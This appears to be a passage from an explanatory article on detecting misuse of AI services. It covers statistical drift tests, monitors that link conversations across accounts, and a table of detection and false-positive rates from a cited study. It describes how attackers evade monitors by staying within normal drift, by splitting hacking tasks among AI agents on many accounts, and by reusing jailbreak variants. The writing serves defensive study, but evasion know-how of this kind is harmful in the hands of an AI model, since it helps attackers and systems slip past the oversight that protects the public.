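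Collecting more data doesn't solve the problem, because larger batches make the test more sensitive to holidays, news events and new products as well as to attacks. If the share of requests on some topic normally varies by a percentage point from day to day, attackers can add half a point without standing out that day, however many requests the service receives. Drift therefore helps patient attackers most, since detecting a small π requires large batches, and harmless changes also become detectable in batches that large.

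If the defender sets the threshold by comparing random batches from one pool of benign data, the threshold reflects only chance variation within that pool. To account for drift, the defender can compare batches from different days and seasons. This gives a more accurate estimate of the false-positive rate, but it raises the threshold, so the test misses more attacks.

### Attacks spread over many accounts

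Testing each account separately avoids much of the dilution, so attackers have a reason to use many accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) studied hacking tasks that an attacker splits among AI agents on different accounts, so that each conversation looks like ordinary engineering work. A standard monitor, which reads one conversation at a time, caught these attacks about a fifth as often as it caught earlier attacks.

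Their own monitor groups similar conversations from different accounts. When a group looks suspicious enough, a language model reads the related conversations together. The monitor isn't trained only on benign data and doesn't use activations, but the experiment shows how much a defender can gain by examining conversations across accounts.

| Benign conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | False-positive rate |
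|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

The gain is modest, and Brown and colleagues say it narrows as benign traffic grows very large. Even in the harder test, about 1% of conversations were harmful, which is probably far more than a public service would see.

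Attackers' requests were easier to link when they made many attempts. Over two months, six people with full knowledge of the monitor tried to get past it. They tended to reuse variants of the same jailbreak even after switching accounts, and the monitor flagged their requests more often as related attempts accumulated. Brown and colleagues still expect that an attacker who works hard enough at disguising the tasks can complete part of the work.

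Detection across accounts also takes time. At a looser setting, with 100 benign conversations per harmful one, the monitor caught 85.0% of attacks, while a standard monitor caught 68.3%. At the 99th percentile, attackers had taken about 25 harmful steps before the monitor detected them, compared with 37 for the standard one. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, a paper on attempts to copy a model, judges from available reports that existing batch-level defences probably detect attacks only after they have happened. It adds that related queries are hard to connect when attackers use many accounts in different locations.

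The usefulness of a late alarm depends on the harm. If an attacker needs thousands of answers to copy a model, suspending the accounts halfway prevents much of the damage. But when a single answer about a nerve agent is enough to cause the harm, the alarm comes too late to stop that attacker, though it may help the defender catch the next one.

Linking accounts also affects the privacy of people who have done nothing wrong. Brown and colleagues' monitor keeps suspicious conversations and passes them to a model that evaluates other people's requests. Keeping activations instead of text may offer little protection. If different prompts always produce different activations, someone with access to the model may be able to recover the text. A service could keep only daily counts for each topic, which would reveal much less about individuals. It could then detect a surge in chemistry questions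 but would have no record of who asked them.
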